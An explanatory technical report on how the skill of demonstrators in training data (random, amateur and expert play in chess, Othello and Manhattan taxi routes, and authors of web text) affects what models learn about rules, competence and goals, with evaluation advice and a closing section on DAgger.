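# How the skill of agents in training data shapes what models learn about agents

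## What recorded behaviour can teach a model about the agents behind it

Many machine-learning models learn from records of behaviour, such as chess games, drivers' routes, the motions of a person operating a robot arm, and text from the web. The people and programs that produced these records vary widely in skill, which affects what a model can learn from them. A model may learn how the domain works, how competent the agents are, or what they want, and data that are useful for learning one of these can be poor for learning another.

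In one chess position, White has advanced the king's pawn and brought the queen to h5 and a bishop to c4, and Black has answered with a pawn on e5 and a knight on c6. White threatens checkmate by capturing on f7 with the queen. Black has 28 legal moves, and 20 of them allow the mate immediately, so a player who picks at random allows it about seven times in ten. A beginner may well move the other knight to f6, which looks purposeful because it attacks the queen, but it allows the mate. A master pushes a pawn to g6, which attacks the queen and blocks its path to f7.

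Given enough games, a model could learn something different from each of these players. The random player eventually tries every legal move, so its games show how the pieces move, but they give no sign that anyone prefers winning to losing. The amateur's games show that people like to attack queens and that they overlook threats. The master's games show sound defence, but they contain almost none of the 20 losing moves, so they almost never show the checkmate that makes the pawn move necessary.

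In this report, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a player, a driver, a writer or a program. A *demonstrator* is an agent whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, such as a game. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the random player's policy in the position above gives every legal move a probability of 1/28. *Skill*, or competence, is how well an agent's actions serve its goal.

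Chess is convenient for studying skill because players have numerical ratings. An *Elo rating* is a measure of playing strength calculated from game results, with higher numbers for stronger players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports a mean rating of 1525 on Lichess, a free chess site that uses a descendant of the Elo system, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time, according to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), and some players on the site are 2600 points apart.

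*Imitation learning* trains a model to predict, and so to reproduce, what demonstrators did. In chess, the model is given a position and predicts the move the player chose. In text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The target is what the agent did, even if the agent should have done something else. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg deliberately chose this target for Maia, a family of nine chess networks, each trained on the games of players in one 100-point rating band. While a conventional chess program looks for the best move, Maia predicts the move that a human of a given strength will play, which in the position above may be knight to f6.

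### Rules, skill and goals

A model that has learned the rules of its domain has a *world model*, an internal picture of the domain's states and how actions change them. An agent's skill is usually a *latent variable*, a property that affects the data without appearing in them, since most text comes with no rating of its author. A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by assigning each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

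A model can learn some of these without the others. A network could know every rule of chess and not recognise that the player to move is a beginner, or it could recognise a beginner by style and still misjudge what the beginner is trying to do. Suppose Black plays the knight to f6 and gets mated. Black may have missed the threat, or may be a parent who saw it and wants their child to win. The trajectory is the same in both cases, and by the definition above the parent's move is a skilled one. An observer therefore has to assume something about skill to infer goals from behaviour, and something about goals to infer skill. Both inferences first require knowing the rules, because the rules determine what a move achieves.

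### Why prediction rewards guessing who is acting

Nobody has to instruct a model to study the agents. The prediction task already pays for it. If the data come from several types of agent, the best available prediction is a weighted average over them:

P(action | history) = Σ over types of P(action | type) × P(type | history)

P(action | type) is the policy of that type in the current situation. P(type | history) is the probability that the agent is of that type, given what it has done so far. Bayes' rule gives this second probability by multiplying each type's prior probability by the probability that the type would have produced each observed action, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies this update with short Python programs as the types, weighting each program by how well it accounts for the observed actions.

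Suppose every position offers two moves, one better than the other. Experts choose the better move 90% of the time and novices 50%, and half the games come from each group. Before any moves, the best prediction gives the better move a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. An expert makes three good moves in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a novice with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. After three good moves, the probability that the player is an expert is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), about 85%, and the predicted probability of a good fourth move rises to about 84%.

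| Moves seen so far | Probability that an expert is playing | Predicted chance of the better move next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| One good move | 64% | 76% |
| Three good moves | 85% | 84% |
| One error | 17% | 57% |
| Three errors | 0.8% | 50% |

In this example, errors are more informative about an agent's skill than good moves. One error multiplies the odds of "novice" by five, while one good move multiplies the odds of "expert" by only 1.8, so it takes nearly three good moves to offset one error. This imbalance depends on the numbers chosen, and good moves would be more informative if experts erred often and novices hardly ever found the better move.

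The training objective penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. In the example, a model that ignores history and predicts 70% every time averages a penalty of 0.88 bits per move, while one that identified the player would average 0.73. Gradient descent adjusts the model to lower this penalty, so it pushes the model towards internal mechanisms that recover some of the difference.

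Real chess has the same structure. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the Maia network for players rated around 1100 correctly predicted 51.5% of the moves of players below about 1600, but only 45.9% of the moves of players above 2000. The network trained on 1900-rated games predicted 48.5% and 53.2% of the same two groups' moves. Using the network for the wrong group therefore lowers accuracy by three to seven percentage points, while the whole gap between Maia and a conventional engine on this task is about six or seven. Their model, Maia-2, takes the ratings of both players as an input. This is an instance of *conditioning*, which means telling a model what kind of agent to predict. When they raised the rating and kept the position the same, the predicted move switched once from a worse move to the best one, and stayed there, in about 22% of positions.

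The formula describes the ideal prediction but doesn't specify how a network computes it. In the two-move example, a network could keep a running count of good moves without having any concept of an expert. The types are whatever groupings help prediction, and they need not match skill. If strong and weak players differed more in their favourite openings than in their accuracy, a model might group them by opening. Where strong and weak players behave identically, the data give a model no reason to tell them apart.

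### A standard formula for imperfect choice

The example simply stipulated 90% and 50%. Researchers who need a policy for an imperfect agent in any situation usually assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, measured by the agent's own reward function and including later rewards. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly value affects the agent's choice. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, as with the random player. As β grows, the agent chooses the best action more often, and at very large β it almost always takes it. If two moves differ in value by one unit, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 2.2. The expert in the example therefore has a β of about 2.2, and the novice,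 who picks the better move 50% of the time, has a β of zero.

The formula can also be used in reverse to infer an agent's goal. Each candidate goal implies values for the actions, the formula converts those values into probabilities, and the goal that makes the observed path most likely gains weight. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses such a calculation as an approximate upper limit on what anyone could infer from its simulated agents' paths. The paper's neural network predicted the right goal in 36% of test episodes when given half of the path and 56% when given all of it, so even a complete trajectory can leave the goal in doubt.

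Only the product of β and the value differences affects behaviour, so an agent with half the β and twice as much at stake acts identically. This is the parent-or-beginner problem in algebraic form, and an analyst who assumes the wrong β can infer the wrong goal. The formula is also a questionable model of human error. At any β above zero, it makes the moves that allow immediate mate the least likely, and knight to f6 is no more likely than an idle push of the rook's pawn. Beginners instead play the knight move because it attacks something and they have missed the mate. A single rationality parameter therefore captures how often people make mistakes much better than which mistakes they make.

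### From chess players to authors

Text is also recorded behaviour. The people who write it differ in knowledge, honesty and purpose, and the mixture formula applies to them unchanged. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that current language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text. It also argues that these representations then influence what the model writes, much as an author's state of mind influences what the author writes. Andreas states that neither claim makes the model as a whole an agent with beliefs. A model trained on text by people who disagree has no single view, but it can continue a given document in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it.

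Andreas's cleanest evidence comes from a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 ten-sentence articles, each by a single author, and trained a small recurrent network on them without labelling the authors. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, recovered the author's type from the fifth token with 98% accuracy. He also tried *steering*, which means changing that activity to see whether behaviour changes. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated matched that type's beliefs.

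He also drew on others' experiments with natural text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive. Its accuracy was 92% against star ratings that the network never saw. Setting the unit's value high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped producing instructions to pour it out.

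None of this concerns skill. The closest evidence Andreas cites is an experiment by Lin and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. An introduction attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and an introduction full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. This is consistent with a model that adjusts its answers to the apparent reliability of the author. But the helpful introduction changed several things at once, including the professor's title, the stated wish to be truthful and the sample answers, so it is unclear whether the model responded to signs of competence or of intent. Andreas described the evidence as narrow slices useful for particular tasks.

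Later work has tested parts of the argument. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the Bayesian part most directly. Six open models read long strings of letters from 40 random processes, each with hidden states that could be inferred only from the letters. Probes recovered the correct probabilities over those hidden states, accounting for 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer, and replacing them with unrelated ones spoiled the models' predictions. The researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well, and the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. So ordinary language models can track a hidden cause. The study doesn't show how quickly they can identify a human author from a paragraph, though other researchers have found estimates of playing strength inside networks trained on chess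 moves alone.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports a more telling experiment on competence. Small networks were trained on arithmetic by named fictional agents, where each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some agents were reliable on every operator and others unreliable on every operator. When a new agent had been right on three operators, the network predicted that it would be right on a fourth, which it had never seen that agent use. In the other version, each agent was reliable on its own subset of operators. The network then predicted that the most reliable new agent would be wrong on the fourth operator, because the agent it most resembled had been wrong on it. A model can generalise about competence only if the data contain agents who are competent across tasks. Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned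 a real language model on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on unrelated ones rose from 39% to 74%. That suggests web text contains a cluster of agents who are reliable across topics, although they concede that superficial patterns in the questions may account for part of the gain.

The evidence is weaker for Andreas's second claim, that the model uses what it infers, than for his first. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) gave six models messages from people who were sharing something they had made and wanted either praise or criticism. A probe identified which they wanted perfectly in all six models, even on unfamiliar wordings where a word-counting classifier did no better than chance. It was almost perfect in two models that had not been trained as assistants. Yet three of the six offered unwanted feedback in more than a third of their replies to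 people who wanted praise.

Kwon's word-counting control is worth using in other probing studies. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a well-known result in which probes read a user's education from a chatbot's internal activity with 96% accuracy. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 97%. The probe's accuracy therefore cannot establish that the chatbot had a model of its user, though it does not rule one out.

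The Professor Smith effect has not proved general either. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert descriptions on nine models and 27 tasks. The descriptions mostly helped or made no significant difference, but stating a level of education had inconsistent effects, and irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert descriptions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%.

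These results are weaker evidence against Andreas than they seem, because both studies used models that had been trained further after next-token prediction, and that training changes the mixture. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, cite Andreas and describe a pretrained model's output as the same weighted average over hidden author states. They argue that later training largely fixes the personality whatever the context. In their comparisons, human dialogue was about as predictable to pretrained models as their own output, but much less predictable to the assistant versions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, similarly argue that pretraining teaches a chatbot's model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They are unsure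 how complete this account is, and Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, suggests that it may become less accurate as later training gets longer and more intensive. A pretrained model is therefore probably the better choice for predicting a varied population, and the word "expert" in a prompt can't be expected to work like the rating input in Maia-2.

### The order in which the questions arise

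Developers first have to choose the demonstrators, because random, amateur and expert behaviour differ in quality and in *coverage*, the range of situations and actions they contain. If the data mixes skill levels, they also have to decide whether to record who acted, so that the model can later take skill as an input. After training, they will want to know whether the model tracks the skill of the agent it is predicting, and whether it can make better decisions than its demonstrators did.

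A language model that has to predict, advise or imitate people needs its own checks. These should test how rational it assumes people are, whether it can convincingly simulate someone with less knowledge than it has, and whether it attributes mistakes to ignorance or bad intent. The hardest choice for anyone trying to infer agents' goals is whether to assume a level of rationality or estimate it from the same behaviour they are using to infer those goals.

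## Choosing between random, amateur and expert behaviour as training data

Random behaviour eventually includes every legal action but carries no information about goals. Experts' actions do reveal their goals, but experts almost never take actions that are legal and bad, so a model trained only on experts has little basis for telling illegal actions from unwise ones.

Under the Boltzmann formula, bad actions quickly become rarer as skill rises. Suppose a position offers two legal moves, one of them five units worse than the other. A random player (β = 0) makes the worse move half the time. At β = 1, it appears about once in 150 visits to the position, and at β = 2.2, the level of the expert in the earlier example, about once in 60,000. An illegal move never appears, so a model would need a very large number of expert games to distinguish the worse legal move from an illegal one.

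Training on expert games puts little pressure on the model to distinguish bad legal moves from illegal ones. Suppose a position has 28 legal moves and the model gives one of them a probability of one in a thousand. In random games the move's true probability is one in 28, and the error adds about 0.13 bits to the model's average loss in that position. In expert games where the true probability is one in 60,000, the model's estimate is too high, so training pushes it down further, towards the probability of an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) also makes the point that, in chess, next-token training on high-quality games gives a model no way to separate illegal moves from strategically bad ones.

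Amateur games fall between random and expert ones. They contain blunders and their consequences, including the checkmate on f7 that is missing from masters' games. But people blunder by playing tempting moves, so legal moves that tempt nobody are rare no matter how weak the players are.

Coverage also depends on which situations the agents reach. Two random chess players seldom reach an orderly endgame, and someone who turns at random at every corner seldom crosses a city. Data from random agents can therefore show every action in the situations it contains but miss large parts of the domain that only purposeful agents reach.

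### Othello: random games against championship games

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) compared random and expert play as training data for Othello, a game in which each new disc must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. They trained the same eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, separately on about 140,000 championship games and on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played in each game, without the board or the rules.

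The network trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93% for an untrained one. Probes that read the contents of each square from a network's internal activity showed the same ordering, with error rates as low as 1.7% for the random-game network and 9.4% for the championship network. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the random-game network's illegal-move rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree. A model can evidently work out a rule without seeing each action in each situation, as long as the data are varied enough.

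But the random-game network had nearly 180 times as many training games as the championship network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the small dataset explained the weak championship result, and trained a chess model on 16 million human games. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, continued the Othello work with only the random-game network, so their results can't be used to compare the two kinds of training data.

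The ranking reverses when the two collections are the same size. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of network on samples of both. With 20,000 games from each, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 17.7% of the time when trained on championship games and 26.8% when trained on synthetic ones, and the other six networks also did better with championship data. GPT-2's error rate fell to 5.6% with all the championship training games, but only to 13.6% with 200,000 synthetic games. Training on synthetic games brought it below 0.1% only with the full set of many millions.

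This doesn't show that champions' games teach the rules better, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on the kind of game it had trained on. Championship play is less varied, so a network can score well on it by knowing the popular moves. To compare the two kinds of training data, researchers would need to train both networks on the same number of games and test each on both kinds. Without that experiment, Othello-GPT's headline figures are mainly evidence that 20 million random games are enough to learn Othello.

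### Routes through Manhattan

Checking whether a model's next moves are legal is also a weak test of whether it has learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. Yet in a grid with 1,000 rows, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

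For their main experiment, the researchers took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They represented each journey as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and generated the routes in three ways. Shortest paths represent a perfect driver. Noisy shortest paths are the shortest after each street's length is randomly changed to imitate traffic. Random walks are legal but indirect. For each kind of route, they trained two sizes of network to predict the next direction and kept the one that predicted unseen routes better.

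All three networks passed the usual checks. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and between 96% and 99% of the complete routes they produced were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97% of the origin-destination pairs that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then added two tests of whether the network tracks its location. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked them after the other. The pair failed if the network then gave any step of any continuation a probability below 1%.

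The distinction test compares two routes that end in different situations and looks for sequences of turns that are legal after one route but illegal after the other. Distinction recall is the share of these sequences that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real. In a detour test, the researchers let the network choose the turns but sometimes replaced its choice with a random legal one.

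| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Network parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
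| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 50% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

Forcing one turn in a hundred made almost a third of the perfect driver's routes invalid. Forced turns barely affected the random-walk network until they made up most of the journey. Even when each forced turn was the one the network rated least likely, rather than a random one, the random-walk network completed 51% of routes validly with 75% of turns forced.

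Here too the training sets differ in size, with 31 times as many random walks as shortest paths, and so do the networks. The noisy-route network was as large as the random-walk network and was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-path network, yet it scored only slightly better than the latter on distinction and slightly worse on compression and detours. The random-walk network had about three times as much data as the noisy-route network (91 million walks against 31 million routes), but its distinction recall was 1.00, compared with 0.24. The amount of data alone is unlikely to explain that difference, although only training sets of equal size would rule it out.

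Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks. Distinction recall was 0.27 for the network trained on championship games and 1.00 for the one trained on random games, while compression was 0.00 and 0.98. With 10% random detours, the championship network finished only 5% of its games without an illegal move, against 97% for the other. The gap in compression is larger than in Manhattan, and the gaps in distinction recall and detours are about as large. But all three are weaker evidence about skill than the Manhattan results, because the amounts of training data differ much more. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the work, Vafa gives the coverage explanation, that random players make even the bad moves that champions avoid.

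### What these tests count as an error

A perfect predictor of expert drivers would fail part of the distinction test. The test counts a turn as accepted only if the network gives it a probability of at least 1%, but drivers who follow shortest paths never take legal turns that lead away from the destination. A recall of 0.20 therefore reflects both streets the network hasn't learned and turns it correctly predicts these drivers won't take. Balogh and Jelasity also object that the threshold is arbitrary and that the results depend on it. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because the network then needs to find only one legal turn at each point.

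The compression test has a related problem when demonstrators vary in skill. The mixture formula implies that the best prediction depends on the history as well as the position, because the history is evidence about who is acting. Two move orders that reach the same chess position may point to players of different strength, and a good predictor should then continue them differently, which would count as an error under the test. The test is therefore doubtful for any mixed human population, though it is fair for random players, whose past moves reveal nothing about them.

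Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, avoided both problems by examining the internal activity of the Manhattan networks. They averaged each network's activity at every intersection and used the averages to read its position on new journeys. In the random-walk network, they could read 99.6% of intersections correctly at least 90% of the time, compared with 12.7% in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one. They also edited the networks' activity to "teleport" the taxi to another intersection. In the random-walk network, the next move suited the new location in more than half of trials for 94% of intersections, compared with 15% of intersections in the shortest-path network.

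The shortest-path network did learn a usable representation of direction. When Beckmann and colleagues steered its internal compass to a chosen bearing, its course differed from that bearing by about 26 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for the random-walk network. So training on expert routes produced a usable representation of direction but a poor map of the streets, much as the coverage argument predicts.

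Their work also shows that a network with a good map can fail the compression test by using it badly, which changes the meaning of the random-walk network's score of 0.50. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes. The errors came later, during the long continuations, which took the network at least 60 moves into a journey while it was still at least 20 from the destination. Such situations made up only 0.1% of the training data, but 5.4% of one set of test journeys. In them, the network's signal for its position weakened and it confused intersections. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

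Random agents leave a gap in coverage because their walks in the training data typically began nine moves from their destination, while the shortest routes for the test journeys were typically 32 moves long. More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks six times instead of once. Compression reached 0.65, and the share of valid routes with 75% random detours was 85%, up from 74% in the original study. They didn't repeat this with shortest paths, so longer training might help the expert-trained network too.

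One more result complicates the claim that random behaviour carries no information about goals. The random-walk network could steer towards a destination, because every training route named its destination at the start and ended there. Among random walks that end at a given corner, turns that keep the corner within reach are more common:

P(action | situation, ends at g) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(ends at g | situation, action)

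The second factor depends only on how the streets connect, so if the data include where each agent ended up, a model can learn how to reach an outcome from agents who weren't trying to reach it. This doesn't teach the model anything about which outcomes anyone wants.

### Chess models that withstood attack better after human games

In chess experiments that seem at first to contradict this, Balogh and Jelasity trained 86-million-parameter networks on six collections of games. Three contained random games, and the largest of these, Random-10M, had 10 million. The others were 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games in which the superhuman program Stockfish played engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games from Karvonen's work. Lichess players vary widely in skill, so this last set is the closest to amateur data. On unseen games of the kind they were trained on,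 the Random-10M and Lichess networks made legal moves almost equally often, 99.86% and 99.85% of the time.

The researchers then played each network against opponents that make only legal moves and try to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent takes over as White after ten moves from a training game, and the network fails if it predicts an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The table gives the share of 1,000 games in which networks trained by next-token prediction failed. The approximate figures are calculated from the increases the paper reports.

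| How the opponent chooses its legal moves | Random-10M | Lichess | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The network's most probable move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| The network's least probable move | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| The move that most misleads a probe reading the board | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

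In games from ordinary openings, the network trained on human games was much harder to make fail in four of the five match-ups. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this robustness was an illusion. They thought a network trained on good play considers only a few moves in each position, and that these moves keep the game close to positions it knows. To test this, they began games with 20, 40 or 60 random moves. The network's failure rate rose steadily against most opponents, and they concluded that it hadn't captured the abstract rules of chess.

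The Lichess network's failures in 39% of games from ordinary openings are enough to show that it hadn't learned the rules, even without the test from random openings. But they don't show that random games would have taught it more. Even after 60 random moves, it failed less often than Random-10M against the same four opponents. Random-10M had the advantage of having trained on random positions, but the Lichess network had 60% more training games and started 50 moves later, which left it less time to fail. The researchers didn't test Random-10M from human positions, so it is unknown which network's performance drops more in unfamiliar positions.

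Game length accounts for some of the difference. Against the random opponent, games lasted 106 moves on average with Random-10M and 50 with the Lichess network, which presumably ended many games early by checkmate. Per 1,000 moves, Random-10M failed about six times and the Lichess network about twice, so the gap shrinks from sixfold to threefold. When the opponent played the network's top-ranked moves, the two networks failed at almost the same rate, between three and four times per 1,000 moves.

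Those favourite-move games are also the only ones in which the Lichess network failed more often than Random-10M. Most of these failures were false predictions that the game was over, according to the paper's breakdown, though its parts don't quite add up to its totals. But 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because someone resigns, so the network may have been predicting a resignation. That would be a sensible prediction about the players, even though the test counts it as a failure.

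The two smallest collections, with 500,000 games each, show no clear advantage for either random or high-quality human data. Networks trained on them made nearly the same share of legal moves, 96.3% for random games and 96.4% for human games. The random opponent broke the random-game network more often (95% of games, against 82% for the human-game network), but the favourite-move opponent broke the human-game network more often (51% against 42%).

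Networks trained on random games learned some things better. Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves to which each network gave at least 1% probability with the full list of legal moves, and the networks trained on random games matched the list more closely. They were also better at recognising the end of a game. In games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, the Random-10M network predicted the end at that point and nowhere earlier in 68% of cases, compared with 31% for the Lichess network. Resignations in the Lichess games can't fully explain this gap, because the Stockfish network scored only 25% and all its training games were played to a finish.

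The chess and Manhattan results are easier to reconcile if we separate knowing every legal action from reliably choosing a legal one. Random behaviour is better for the first. A large human dataset can be as good or better for the second, at least in chess, because the model can stick to actions it has seen work many times. In Manhattan, a single detour took the network trained on shortest paths somewhere no training route would go, whereas 16 million human chess games contain many odd positions. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

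### Choosing the data

The choice should start from what the model has to do.

| Purpose | Data to start with | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the domain or judge any legal action | Random actions, begun from many different situations | Few long or purposeful episodes |
| Predict what a certain group of people will do | Records of that group, at its own level of skill | Reading "nobody does this" as "this is impossible" |
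| Act well in familiar situations | A large record of skilled behaviour | Failure after an unusual event |
| Infer what agents want | Behaviour of agents whose skill is known or can be estimated | Mistaking errors for preferences |

Starting some random episodes partway through human ones is worthwhile when training a simulator. This keeps the full range of actions while adding situations that only purposeful agents reach. It would fill the gap that weakened the random-walk network in Manhattan, where Beckmann and colleagues likewise suggest adding long journeys that are still far from their destination.

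Choosing between amateurs and experts is harder, because none of these experiments varied human skill while holding the number of games fixed. The nearest comparison is between the Lichess and Stockfish networks. An improved look-ahead opponent, which adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, broke the Lichess network in 48% of games and the Stockfish network in 64%. But the Lichess network was trained on twice as many games, and the favourite-move opponent broke it more often than the Stockfish network. In principle, amateur data should be safer for a model that will meet mistakes, because expert data also lack examples of recovering from them. A developer who chooses amateur data for this reason should check that its mistakes resemble those the model will face.

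Skilled data can be supplemented with the rules if a program can list the legal actions. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to spread their probability evenly over all legal options at each step instead of predicting the option a player chose. This brought the predictions of networks trained on human games much closer to the true list of legal moves. Such a network no longer predicts what people do, so the method suits a simulator but not a model like Maia, which is meant to predict human moves. These networks also became unreliable late in the game. Against the random opponent, the Lichess version lasted 132 moves on average but failed in 91% of games, often soon after passing 150 moves, the length of the longest game in its training data. For a model that has to predict people and never break a rule, it is simpler to train on human behaviour and use a separate program to remove illegal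 actions from the output.

### Testing for a false appearance of understanding

Every network discussed here that had enough data scored very well on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, so a high legality score should be only the start of testing. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding.

1. Compare data sources at equal size. Train on matched samples of each source, double the sample a few times, and test every model on every source. If a model does well on its own source and badly on the other, it has learned the habits of its demonstrators and only part of the rules. If the ranking changes with sample size, as it did in Othello, a single comparison of two finished models is not evidence about skill.

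2. Interrupt the model. Replace 1% of its actions with random legal ones, then 10% and 50%, and let it continue each time. A steep fall at 1% is the clearest warning in the Manhattan results. Begin some episodes from random situations as well, and include the situations that are rarest in the training data, since those are where a random-trained model is likely to fail.

3. Check rules that skilled agents seldom trigger, such as the end of a game. Run episodes past the longest one in the training data too. A sudden collapse at that length suggests that the model's grasp of the rules is tied to the position in the sequence.

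4. Search for errors on purpose. An opponent that looks one move ahead for the most likely illegal reply costs 10 to 20 times as much computing as one that consults the model once per move, but it finds far more. Vafa's detours, which use the least probable legal move, did little better than random moves in chess and sometimes worse. The test should use the same sampling settings as the finished system. When the networks drew from their four most probable options instead of always taking the top one, the random opponent's success against the Lichess network rose from 11% to 25%.

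5. Compare the full set of actions the model considers possible with the set the rules allow, at several probability thresholds. For a random-trained model, a missing legal action is an error. For an expert-trained model it may be an accurate prediction, and the way to find out is to put the model in a situation where that action is the only good one.

6. Read the model's internal picture of the situation, then change it. A probe that reads the situation accurately doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Balogh and Jelasity trained some chess networks together with a probe that came to read the board almost perfectly, and the networks were about as easy to break as before. In Manhattan and in Othello, by contrast, edits to the internal picture did change the predicted moves. The difference may lie in where the researchers looked, since the chess probes read only the last layer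 and the Manhattan edits worked best at layer 11 of 48. If edits at every layer leave the predictions unchanged, the probe's accuracy should count for nothing. If they work and the model still fails the earlier checks, it may have learned the rules and lost track of its situation, and more data from the situations where it fails are a better remedy than a different kind of demonstrator.

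## Mixing novices with experts and marking who acted

A model trained to imitate only experts learns what to do in the situations experts reach. Its first mistake takes it into a situation they don't reach, where it has no examples to copy. This makes another mistake more likely, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on. Errors can compound like this even if the model matches the experts in almost every situation they reach.

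Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an upper bound on the average number of mistakes an imitator makes. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the imitator would make Tε of them per attempt on average. When they do, the upper bound is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the average without such effects is 0.1 mistakes and the upper bound is 10. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 5, and it nearly quadruples when the task becomes twice as long.

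Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the imitator determine which situations come up and the expert determine what to do in them:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own trajectories.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

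Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game whose track floats in space. Training the imitator on more laps by a human driver didn't make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, it no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, an imitator trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its play contained no examples of getting unstuck. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, point out that ample expert demonstrations can also solve the problem. The racing result suggests that the extra demonstrations have to differ from one another.

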